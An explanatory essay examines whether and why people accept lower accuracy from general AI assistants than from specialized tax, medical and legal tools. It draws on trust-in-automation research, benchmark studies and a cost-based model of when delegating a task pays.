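# Why people accept lower reliability from general assistants than from specialized tools

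## What would it mean to accept lower reliability from a general assistant?

General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that handle many kinds of task through one interface, usually a chat window. People use them for work that dedicated tools already do, such as answering tax questions, translation and legal research, often while doubting the answers. One possible reason is that people demand less accuracy from a tool that does many things than from a tool that does one. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it directly, and price and people's beliefs about the tools would also explain the behaviour.

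Suppose a worker who earned overtime pay last year asks a chatbot whether she owes tax on it, and it wrongly answers that she owes nothing. In CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* (March 2026), Julie Siegel, a former deputy chief of staff at the US Treasury, says a language model might make this mistake because a tax form has the headline "No tax on overtime", even though not all overtime pay is exempt. If the worker finds the mistake in time, she is annoyed, but she corrects the figure and asks the same chatbot about something else that evening. If the tax program she had paid for had made the same mistake, she would have wanted her money back.

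The two cases differ in more than the breadth of the tool, so this may not be a double standard. She paid for the program, so there is something to refund. She also wanted only an explanation from the chatbot, but a finished return from the program. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish consultation, where a person takes suggestions but makes the decision herself, from delegation, where she lets the system's output stand. A person can tolerate a good deal of error when she is only consulting.

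A calculation error in TurboTax can also cost the worker less than a chatbot's error. TurboTax's *Tax Return Lifetime Guarantee* commits the company, with some limits, to pay the penalty and interest that result from a calculation error in its program, whereas someone who acts on a chatbot's error pays for it herself. If only cost mattered, the worker should be more forgiving of the program. But the guarantee may also lead her to expect near-perfect arithmetic, which would make a single error more of a shock.

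The worker is invented, but many people are in her position. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) reports an Adobe survey in which 26% of US workers planned to use AI to help file their taxes, up from 11% a year before. When Adobe asked Americans about their worries, 52% said the AI might misinterpret tax law and 49% named the accuracy of its advice or calculations. *How often did Americans turn to AI for help with their taxes* (Government Technology, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted four times as many tax queries on ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Yet in a poll reported in Accounting Today's *Fewer taxpayers trust AI for tax prep*, the share of filers who would consider trusting AI over a professional to file their taxes fell from 43% to 37%.

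The figures are too imprecise to show that people use assistants they don't trust. The people who worry may not be the ones who use the assistants, and the number of queries grows with the number of ChatGPT users. About 30% of the queries were about filing forms and using tax software, so some came from people who were also using a specialized program.

### General assistants and specialized tools

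*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out actions for a user "across one or more domains". It contrasts these assistants with early versions of Siri and Alexa, which used narrow AI for jobs such as identifying the type of request a user had made. Newer assistants run on foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many uses. For the question of reliability, the important feature is the range of tasks a system is offered for. A general assistant is an AI system that its maker offers for many kinds of task through one interface. A specialized tool is one that its maker builds and presents for one domain or task, even if it runs on a general model.

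General assistants and specialized tools are ends of a continuum. OpenAI's *Service terms* cover "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that other people configure and publish, sometimes with their own content and outside applications. A GPT for tax questions is a specialized tool by this definition, although it may use the same model as ordinary ChatGPT. A tax program with a built-in assistant trained on tax data is further along, and a calculator that works out one deduction is at the far end. So when people seem to hold two tools to different standards, the tools may have different models and data, or they may differ only in what their makers call them.

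Specialized tools can also be unreliable. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), which represents taxpayers within the US tax agency, cited an informal Washington Post review in which chatbots from two leading tax preparation companies gave inaccurate or irrelevant answers up to half the time.

### What people require, believe and do

Reliability is the share of a given kind of task on which a system gives a correct result. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), people judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an automated aid that was right 93% of the time. That aid had a single reliability because it did only one kind of task, whereas a general assistant has a separate reliability for each kind of task it does. A person who knows how well it edits letters may still not know how well it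 reads tax law.

No aid needs to be perfect to be worth having. As Bartlett and McCarley point out, a person may do better with a fallible aid than alone. The question is how fallible. The acceptance threshold is the lowest reliability at which a person will delegate a given task. It depends on what an error costs and on the outside option, meaning what she would do without the tool: work it out alone, ask someone, or go without. (It is possible to write this dependence as a formula.)

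A person rarely knows how reliable a tool is, so she acts on its expected accuracy, which is how often she believes it is right. She delegates when expected accuracy reaches her threshold. Calibration is the match between expected accuracy and reliability. She can overestimate or underestimate a tool's reliability, and she can be well calibrated for one task but not for another.

Trust differs from reliance, which means acting on what a system produces. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. In Lee and See's examples, an operator trusts the automation but does not use it, either because she has no time to engage it or because the effort of doing so outweighs the benefit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*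 (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may also have to rely on a system she trusts little. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people relied on the AI when it was right and declined to when it was wrong.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described two ways people misjudge how much to rely on automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped, often because of frequent false alarms. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the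 benefit of them.

In experiments with AI advice, overreliance usually means acting on a system's output when that output is wrong, which researchers can count case by case. Suppose someone delegates a hundred small questions to an assistant that she knows to be 90% reliable. If she checks none of the answers, she will act on about ten wrong ones, and each will count as overreliance. Her decision to delegate may still have been sensible if the errors did little harm and checking was slow. A high count therefore does not show that she misjudged the assistant or holds it to a low standard.

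Lee and See add a property of trust, functional specificity, that matters more for a general assistant than for an autopilot. Trust has high specificity when it follows the capabilities of particular functions, and low specificity when it reflects the system as a whole. A person with system-wide trust applies one level of trust to every function instead of judging each by its own record. This makes little difference for a tool with one function. But if an assistant edits prose well and miscalculates deductions, any single level of trust will be too low for the editing or too high for the calculations.

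People can adjust their trust to the task when the differences between tasks are plain enough. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files and send messages. The students gave it wide freedom to find a document or plan a schedule. When the task was to write and send an email to a professor, their trust fell to 3.10 on a five-point scale, and their wish to approve the action first rose to 4.65. They often tolerated imperfect output but objected to an action that they could not undo and that someone else would see. They were distinguishing tasks by their consequences, though, which does not show that they knew which tasks the agent more often got right. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, beliefs about accuracy partly carried over from one task to the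 next.

Lee and See also list purpose as a basis for trust, meaning that people tend to trust automation to do what its designer intended, if they know what that was. A tax program has an obvious purpose, but the maker of a general assistant has named no particular task, so it is unclear what a user should infer. She might conclude that the maker vouches for everything, or for nothing in particular.

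### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose the assistant correctly answers 80% of questions like the worker's tax question and the program answers 95% (both figures are invented), yet she keeps using the assistant. At least three states of mind would lead her to do so.

| Explanation | Accuracy she requires, at equal cost | Accuracy she believes the assistant has | What would change her choice |
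|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 75% from the assistant, 90% from the program | 80% | The assistant's accuracy falling below 75% |
| Overestimated accuracy | 90% from either | 92% | Learning the true figure |
| Convenience | 90% from either | 80% | A program as cheap and quick to reach |

The claim worth testing is that generality itself lowers the reliability people require when price, effort and stakes are the same. Those conditions matter because people accept lower reliability from any tool that is free and already open on the screen, since the alternative is more trouble. That effect would hold equally for a free calculator, so it isn't specific to general assistants.

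Overestimated accuracy has the most direct experimental support as a cause of delegation. Biswas and colleagues gave 240 people one simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and let them accept its output or act on their own. The main predictor of delegation was how accurate participants believed the assistant to be. They revised those beliefs about half as fast as the evidence warranted, so people who start out too optimistic can stay so for some time, and would stay so even longer if they didn't notice the assistant's errors. The experiment had no specialized tool for comparison, so it cannot show whether people overestimate general assistants more than other tools.

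Convenience fits what Lee and See wrote about effort, and Siegel offers a similar explanation for taxes. She told CBS News that people are turning to language models because the government withdrew Direct File, its free filing tool. If she is right, users' standards may not have changed, only their alternatives. This is one former official's interpretation, but an assistant's appeal does depend partly on what else is available.

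There is little evidence that people set a lower threshold for general assistants beyond the behaviour this is supposed to explain. Perhaps they judge a general assistant as they would a well-read friend, whom nobody expects to be right about everything, or tolerate its errors because it is useful for other things. The three explanations can also all be true of the same person.

Records of what people do cannot show whether they have accepted lower reliability. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a model to label the user's next message in 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations. In replies to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 28.7% of users' messages asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible objection. Some of those users may have thought the answer was certain to be right, while others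 may have thought it good enough or checked it in another tab, and the transcripts look the same in each case.

### An experiment that would isolate generality

To find out whether generality lowers the threshold, a researcher would have to vary only generality. Participants could answer tax questions for money, with a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. Half would read that their tool is an assistant for many kinds of task, and half that it is only for tax questions. The screen, speed, price and answers would be the same for both groups. The researcher could script the answers in advance, as Biswas and colleagues did. Everyone would also have the same alternative to using the tool, such as answering unaided.

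The researcher would then show each participant accuracy records for questions of exactly this kind, from 50 correct in 100 to 100 in 100, and ask at each level whether the participant would hand over the question. The lowest level at which the participant says yes is their acceptance threshold. To give participants a reason to answer honestly, the researcher would pick one of each person's choices at random and carry it out for real money.

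Participants may not believe the accuracy record they are shown. Suppose both groups require 85% accuracy, but people with the general assistant suspect that its published score is too high and subtract five points. They will then require a published score of 90%, which will make it look as though generality raised their standard, even though they only trust the score less. The researcher therefore has to ask what accuracy participants expect after seeing the record, and compare the groups' thresholds using that expected accuracy rather than the published score.

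If the group with the general assistant still switched at a lower level of reliability, generality would be lowering the reliability people require. If both groups switched at the same level, people's beliefs or the cost of the alternatives would have to explain what they do outside the laboratory. People might also demand more reliability from the general assistant, perhaps because they assume it wasn't designed for any particular task.

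Most research on tools and trust departs from this design in one of two ways. Some studies change only a tool's label and leave people to guess its accuracy, so the results reflect both the accuracy people require and the accuracy they assume. Others look at which products people choose, but those choices also depend on price, habit and ease of access.

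## Are general assistants in fact less reliable than specialized tools?

A calculator or a tax program is usually more accurate than a general assistant at the job it does. But many newer specialized tools are themselves language models with a company's own documents and instructions added, and general models have matched or beaten several of them in recent tests.

### Medical questions

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are AI tools that answer doctors' clinical questions. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, published a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared both tools with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Dennstädt explains in *Medicine* that each system answered 500 questions from MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, which scores answers against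 physicians' criteria. The researchers also collected 100 anonymized queries that doctors had typed into the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve physicians, who didn't know which system had written each answer, rated the answers to these queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. They also rated answers from Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results.

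| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

All three general models beat both clinical tools on every test, but the margins varied widely. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 on MedQA and by more than 14 points on HealthBench. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general models did better on most of the doctors' individual queries, not only on average.

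The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, but their written comments often said that OpenEvidence and Google's overview left out safety-relevant information. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. When a tool declines, the doctor has to look elsewhere but doesn't get a wrong answer, so a tool with a lower average score doesn't necessarily mislead doctors more often.

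Oermann and colleagues suspect that the general models' broader training data and faster development outweigh later specialization in medicine. They cannot confirm this, because the companies do not publish how the clinical tools work.

OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, alleging "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, gives both sides of the dispute. One objection is that general models may have been trained on the MedQA and HealthBench answers. Peer reviewers had raised this before publication, and the researchers added the 100 doctors' queries in response. UpToDate objected that this sample was small, that others could not reproduce it, and that it had no rigorous standard for a right answer. The researchers had published their scoring rubric and some sample questions but not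 the full set.

The alleged conflict of interest concerns the hospital's in-house medical AI. OpenEvidence said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and journal required.

The contamination objection mostly doesn't apply to the doctors' queries, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most compelling part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that a holistic rating favours general models because they write more fluently. Style may therefore explain some of the roughly 0.3-point gap. MedQA is no longer much use for comparing the systems. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company's newer Darwin model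 scored 100% on it in September.

Soon after the *Nature Medicine* paper, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. In their study, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, again without knowing the source. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Physicians judged OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equally accurate in the rest. Against all three models together, OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

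Answer length affected these judgements. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter one. But OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length does not explain its lead over them.

A bigger worry is that OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 it contacted completed the evaluation. However, half of the physicians who completed it had no OpenEvidence account, and the tool also led on 187 HealthBench questions, though by a smaller margin.

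In both studies, the real queries came from the kind of tool that won. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may ask the two kinds of tool different questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. If many doctors do the same, each study tested the winner on questions that its users already thought it was suited to. A fairer test would draw questions from both kinds of tool.

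### Legal research

Legal research tools were once clearly more reliable than general models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which commercial legal research tools gave false or invented information on 17% to 33% of queries, while general models did so on at least 58%.

Legal tools no longer had an advantage in accuracy when Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage against ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers to 200 US legal research questions without knowing which product had written them. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, as did the legal tools on average. The legal tools scored 6 points higher on how well valid sources supported their answers. ChatGPT did better on sources only when a question needed the latest information, which it could find on the open web.

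These results may make legal tools as a group look better than they are, because Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal research companies, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. An earlier system, in which a general model read statutes retrieved by a search, had scored between 66% and 70%.

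The two commercial tools made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw AI answered yes 596 times when the official answer was no, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws on the official list. One question was whether a state may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment payments. Westlaw AI wrongly said that Alaska may, citing unrelated sections of law, and Lexis+ AI missed Alabama, which does allow it. Westlaw's search box accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the context they provided, which may have reduced its accuracy.

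A third tool, STARA, did much better, with 83%. Some of the same researchers had built it specifically to search statutes, and it keeps track of definitions and cross-references that an ordinary text search can miss. Its score rose to 92% after they found that government attorneys had left some laws off the official list. They looked for these omissions mainly among STARA's apparent errors, so only the 83% is comparable with the other tools' scores. Even the 83% shows that specialization can make a tool much more accurate when its design fits the task.

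The gain also depends on the underlying model. *Parthenon Law* (2026) compares the same models on 1,251 legal matters with and without a legal harness, which is the set of instructions and tools that surround a model. With the harness, the share of matters that GPT-5.5 got entirely right rose from 3.8% to 11.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose only from 11.8% to 12.0%. On open-ended Chinese legal tasks, *LexRubric* (2026) ranks general models above most models trained for law, probably because most of the legal models are older. LegalOne-8B, a small legal model, still beat several general ones.

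Reliability scores depend as much on how strictly researchers grade as on which tool they test. Harvey (2026), which sells a legal tool that can run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that the model scored 92.7% on one of Harvey's tests and 2.5% on another, which gives credit only when an answer meets every requirement.

The newest large test of general models on US legal research shows the same effect. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 413 questions written by practising attorneys, along with tools for searching the web and case law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85% of the available marks, but only 42.9% of its answers met every criterion and cited valid sources. A typical question had nine criteria. A model with an independent 85% chance of meeting each one would meet all nine on about 23% of questions (0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23). Claude did better, probably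 because its misses were concentrated in the harder questions.

The right measure of the model's reliability depends on how its answer will be used. An answer that is 85% complete can be very useful to a lawyer who wants a draft to correct, but someone who plans to file it unchanged needs every part to be right.

Without search tools, Claude's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. The same general model can therefore vary greatly in reliability depending on whether it looks anything up. Results also varied by area of law, with the models averaging 44% fully correct answers in health law and 15% in family law. Drozdov and colleagues did not test any legal products, so these scores do not show that a specialized tool would have done better.

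### Guesses and inconsistent answers

A general assistant can produce an answer to almost any question, including ones it has no good basis for answering. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT failed to find the documents it needed for eight questions. It said so, but often answered anyway from what it had learned in training, which earned it some partial credit. This is reasonable if the user reads the warning, but invented citations come without one. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

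A percentage of correct answers hides this problem because it counts a wrong guess the same as "I don't know", even though only the wrong guess misleads the user. Specialized AI tools can mislead users in the same way. Westlaw AI, for example, cited unrelated statutes for Alaska.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question because they normally choose their words partly at random. Most of the tests above reveal little about this variation. Drozdov and colleagues ran each question once, and Feng and colleagues used settings that suppress it in the general models.

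Suppose an assistant gets 90% of questions right on a single try. If it always fails on the same 10%, it will also get 90% right three times in a row. If every question instead carries a separate 10% risk of error on each try, it will get only 73% right all three times (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Asking each question once cannot distinguish these two assistants. Asking again can sometimes expose errors that vary, because the answers will disagree, but it won't expose errors that recur every time. Specialized AI tools can be inconsistent too. Lexis+ AI sometimes answered differently depending on whether Afane and colleagues asked about selected states or all 50.

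### How conventional software fails

A tax program's calculator follows rules that a programmer wrote, so the same figures always produce the same result. If a rule is out of date or the programmer misread the law, the result is wrong for everyone in the same situation. A few complaints can then expose the mistake, and one update can correct it for all of them. This makes it easier for a company to guarantee its calculations, as TurboTax does. A language model's mistake, by contrast, may appear with one wording of a question but not another, and retraining the model to fix it may change other answers.

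Conventional software also tends to give no answer to questions outside its scope. A deduction calculator has no box for a question about child custody, and a database with no entry for a drug returns nothing, whereas a language model may supply a plausible dose.

Some failures of conventional software are harder to notice. If the worker from the tax example types her total pay into the box for overtime, the program will calculate correctly, but from the wrong number. If she had described her job to an assistant, it might have spotted the mistake. An empty search result can also mislead a user who takes it to mean that no such law exists. STARA can fail this way because it may narrow the search with a keyword filter, which can discard a relevant statute before the language model reads it.

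A general assistant can also use a specialized tool. If it passes a sum to a calculator, the answer will be correct as long as it chooses the right calculation and enters the right figures. It can still misunderstand what the user needs.

### Where the choice costs accuracy

General assistants are most clearly less reliable when they answer from memory a question that a maintained table or a fixed formula could answer. For example, EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (November 2026) reports that 23 AI models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services, and did better at explaining the law. A current directory of legal aid offices would be a safer source for a referral, though it could not explain an eviction notice.

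General models are less accurate than a tool like STARA at surveying the law in all 50 states, but perhaps no less accurate than the commercial legal products. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT answered ordinary legal research questions as accurately as the legal tools but was weaker on sources, so the main drawback of choosing it is the extra work of checking citations. On exam-style medical knowledge, general models have done at least as well as clinical tools. The two main studies of questions doctors ask while treating patients disagree, and neither used a neutral set of questions.

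None of these tests covered tax, but the same distinction probably applies to the worker with overtime pay. She may lose little accuracy by asking ChatGPT what the exemption means, but she should let the tax program calculate the deduction. If she types her question into the program's own chatbot, she is again relying on a language model, which may be no more accurate than ChatGPT.

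## How accurate must a tool be before delegating to it pays?

A person can sensibly pick the less accurate of two tools if the more accurate one takes too much time or money to find, buy and learn. A formula for her acceptance threshold shows how much accuracy she should give up. If she follows it, she will often require less accuracy from a general assistant than from a specialized tool, even though she minds their errors equally.

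### The threshold without checking

Suppose the worker with overtime pay gives a tool her question and acts on the answer without checking it. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. A right answer benefits her by B, and a wrong one costs her L. Each use also costs her c, mostly the time it takes to type the question and read the reply. Before the first use she has to find, buy and learn the tool, at a cost of F. If she uses it n times, that adds F/n to the cost of each use. On average, a delegated question is then worth

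pB − (1 − p)L − c − F/n

Her outside option is worth U. Delegation pays when the delegated question is worth at least as much, which means that

p ≥ (U + L + c + F/n) / (B + L)

The right-hand side is her acceptance threshold. As an invented example, let B = $10, L = $20, U = $4, c = $1 and F = $30. Her $4 outside option could be working out the answer herself, if she would be right 87% of the time and the effort cost her $2.

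Suppose a specialized tool and a general assistant each cost $30 to start using and $25 per use after that, and a right answer from either is worth $30. Someone uses the specialized tool for ten tax questions and the assistant for 300 questions on all sorts of subjects. The initial $30 then adds $3 to each use of the specialized tool and 10 cents to each use of the assistant. To break even, the specialized tool has to be right 93% of the time (28/30), and the assistant 84% (25.1/30).

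An error costs her $20 whichever tool makes it, so she requires less accuracy from the assistant only because it is $2.90 cheaper per question. Dividing that saving by B + L gives the most accuracy she should give up for it, about 10 percentage points.

The accuracies imagined earlier for the worker's two tools, 80% for the assistant and 95% for the tax program, differ by more than that. With these costs, an unchecked answer is worth $4.50 to her if it comes from the program and $2.90 if it comes from the assistant. Her outside option is worth $4, so she should not act on the assistant's answers unchecked even if she had no tax program.

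Breadth lowers the accuracy a tool needs only by giving the user more occasions to use it. A translator who opens a specialized dictionary 300 times a year can also accept 84% accuracy, if the costs are the same. Someone who opens a general assistant only for ten tax questions needs it to be 93% accurate.

What the worker would do without the assistant can matter more than how many times she uses it. If she would otherwise leave the question unanswered, and that is worth nothing to her, the assistant has to be right only 70% of the time. The withdrawal of Direct File, the government's free tax-filing tool, may have lowered the accuracy some people need from an assistant by removing one of their alternatives.

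### The threshold with checking

Now suppose she checks each answer, at a cost of k, and catches a share d of the errors. When she catches one, she falls back on her outside option and gets U instead of losing L. The errors she misses still cost her L. If she never rejects a right answer, delegation pays when

p ≥ [(1 − d)(U + L) + c + k + F/n] / [B − dU + (1 − d)L]

If checking costs $1 and catches 80% of errors, the assistant's threshold falls from 84% to 64%, while the specialized tool's falls only from 93% to 91%. Checking lowers the average cost of an error, so extra accuracy is worth less relative to the $2.90 saving. With checking, the assistant that is right 80% of the time is worth $5.70 a question, more than the program that is right 95% of the time, so the worker should now choose the assistant.

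Checking pays only if more than about 5% of the answers are wrong. Checking an answer costs $1 and catches 80% of errors, and each error she catches saves her $24, because she gets $4 instead of losing $20. She would gain nothing by checking the program.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a similar model, in which a worker does a task herself, delegates it, or delegates it and checks the result. It shows that small differences in ability can lead to completely different choices. In the tax example, with an assistant that is right 80% of the time, someone who would catch 43% of its errors should answer every question herself, while someone who would catch 45% should delegate every question and check the answers.

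They also distinguish the worker's costs from her employer's. If a wrong answer costs the firm $20 but costs her only $5, she will, without any bias or misjudgement, delegate to an assistant that is right 67% of the time and not check its answers, while the firm would want it to be right 84% of the time. Huang and colleagues find that a more capable AI can reduce the quality of the work an employer gets, because workers who are poor at checking stop doing the task themselves.

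How long checking takes depends on the work. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, models an expert who asks an AI for a draft, reviews it and redoes the task if the draft is unsatisfactory. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a draft, with the review time based on how long graders took. GPT-5, a model from 2025, took about 4.5 minutes to write a draft.

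Drafting and reviewing therefore take 28% as long as doing the task. Asking for a draft saves time if more than 28% of drafts are good enough to keep. Graders rated GPT-5's work better than the expert's 39% of the time. If experts kept only those drafts and redid the rest from scratch, they would spend about 360 minutes per task, 11% less than if they did every task themselves. *Counting the Bandages* points out that even an instant, flawless model could make experts at most 3.7 times faster unless review also became faster.

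The 28% threshold is low because *GDPval* assumes that review catches every error. Wrong answers then do no harm, so L drops out of the formula. In the tax example, perfect checking would lower the assistant's threshold to 35%, but missing one error in five would raise it to 64%.

Real checking can be much worse than that. Huang and colleagues apply their model to a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases both with and without AI. A diagnosis counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions. The clinician got 17 cases right alone, the AI alone got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15. Working with the AI took the clinician about two-thirds as long as working alone. From these results, Huang and colleagues infer that checking took 62% as long as an unaided diagnosis and caught only 9% of the AI's errors.

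The 9% is a very rough estimate, since it depends on a single extra correct case. It also assumes that the clinician either accepted the AI's answer or started again, though a clinician might combine its opinion with their own. Still, the example shows that someone can spend a long time checking and get little protection from it.

### When breadth makes little difference

The table shows how the thresholds in the tax example change with the circumstances. Checking always costs $1.

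| Situation | Specialized tool, 10 uses | General assistant, 300 uses |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 93% | 84% |
| No checking, outside option worth nothing | 80% | 70% |
| Checking catches 80% of errors | 91% | 64% |
| Checking catches 20% of errors | 96% | 85% |
| No checking, an error costs $200 | 99% | 98% |
| No checking, specialized tool already bought and 95% accurate | 83% | 95% |

When errors are very costly, a small difference in accuracy outweighs the cost of getting a better tool. If a wrong answer costs $200 instead of $20, the worker should give up at most 1.4 points of accuracy to save $2.90. Checking also helps less. Even if she catches 80% of errors, the assistant has to be right 92% of the time for delegating to pay.

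If errors are hard to catch, checking may not lower the threshold. If she catches only 20% of errors, the assistant must be 85% accurate to be worth using with checking and 84% without, so she is better off not spending the dollar to check. A fake legal citation that looks genuine could easily be this hard to catch, as could a mistake about a tax rule she has never heard of.

The case for the assistant also weakens once she owns the specialized tool. She has already spent the $30, so it should no longer affect her choice. If the program is right 95% of the time, each answer is now worth $7.50 to her, and this is the alternative she should compare the assistant with. The assistant would then also have to be about 95% accurate, whether or not she checked its answers. Many people who ask a chatbot about tax while their tax program is open are in this position, although switching to the program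 may still take some effort.

All of these calculations require the user to know p for the question she is asking. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) considers a user who knows only a tool's average quality, while its accuracy varies between similar-looking tasks. Gans compares the tool's knowledge to a bridge with safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average length of the span she is on is 6.8 metres. In the same way, users may run into a tool's weak areas more often than the simple average suggests. How much more often depends on where the gaps in the tool's knowledge lie, and Gans chose his assumptions about that to keep the mathematics simple.

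A tool whose average accuracy is too low can still be worth using if the worker knows where it is weak. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of half her questions and 65% of the other half. Its average of 80% is below the accuracy she needs to delegate without checking, so she shouldn't use it if she can't tell the two halves apart. If she can, she should delegate the easier half and gain about $3 on each question.

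### The 70% crossover

Experiments with older kinds of automation offer a rough check on this reasoning. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon reviewed studies of automated aids that tell people whether something, such as a fault or a threat, is present. They used 35 data points from 20 studies, or 16 according to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012). Each data point compared people's performance with an imperfect aid to their performance without one.

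Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons between several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. They fitted a line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

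The crossover measures how well people perform with an aid, not whether they are willing to use one or how much error they say they would accept. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability is below about 0.75, even when they would do better to ignore it. The tax example also gives a threshold of 70% when the outside option is worth nothing, but the match is a coincidence because the example's numbers are invented.

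Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to help controllers. They dropped several of the earlier studies, often because these had no suitable comparison without the aid, and added three others. They also measured the size of each effect, not only whether it was significant. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a crossover of 0.65, close to the earlier figure, but with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.72.

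The estimate is so uncertain partly because only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover. Treating 70% as a minimum standard for AI would be a mistake.

The threshold probably also varies from person to person. Most participants in these studies were not experts at the task. Rein and colleagues suggest that experienced air traffic controllers, who already perform very well, might do worse with an aid that is 80% or even 90% reliable. This agrees with the formula, in which a better alternative to the tool raises the threshold.

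The participants also had advantages that chatbot users may lack. They could see all the information the aid used, and they knew from warnings or practice that it made mistakes. Someone who asks an assistant about unfamiliar law may have nothing to compare the answer with, and would probably need a more reliable aid than the participants did.

A reliability score can change drastically with the choice of cases. On traffic data from Washington, the aviation software at its best was right 96% of the time if Rein and colleagues gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored. If they gave it no credit for those pairs, many of which no controller would have worried about, the score fell to 19%. The first score is far above the crossover and the second is far below it. A general assistant's score could likewise rise or fall with the number of easy questions in the test.

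Even a fairly unreliable aid can help if people work harder to make up for it. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, people did better on a monitoring task with an alarm system that was only 68.75% reliable than with no alarms. But they had to give the task more attention, and their relative performance on a simultaneous task declined. Measuring only the monitoring task would have missed part of the burden of checking.

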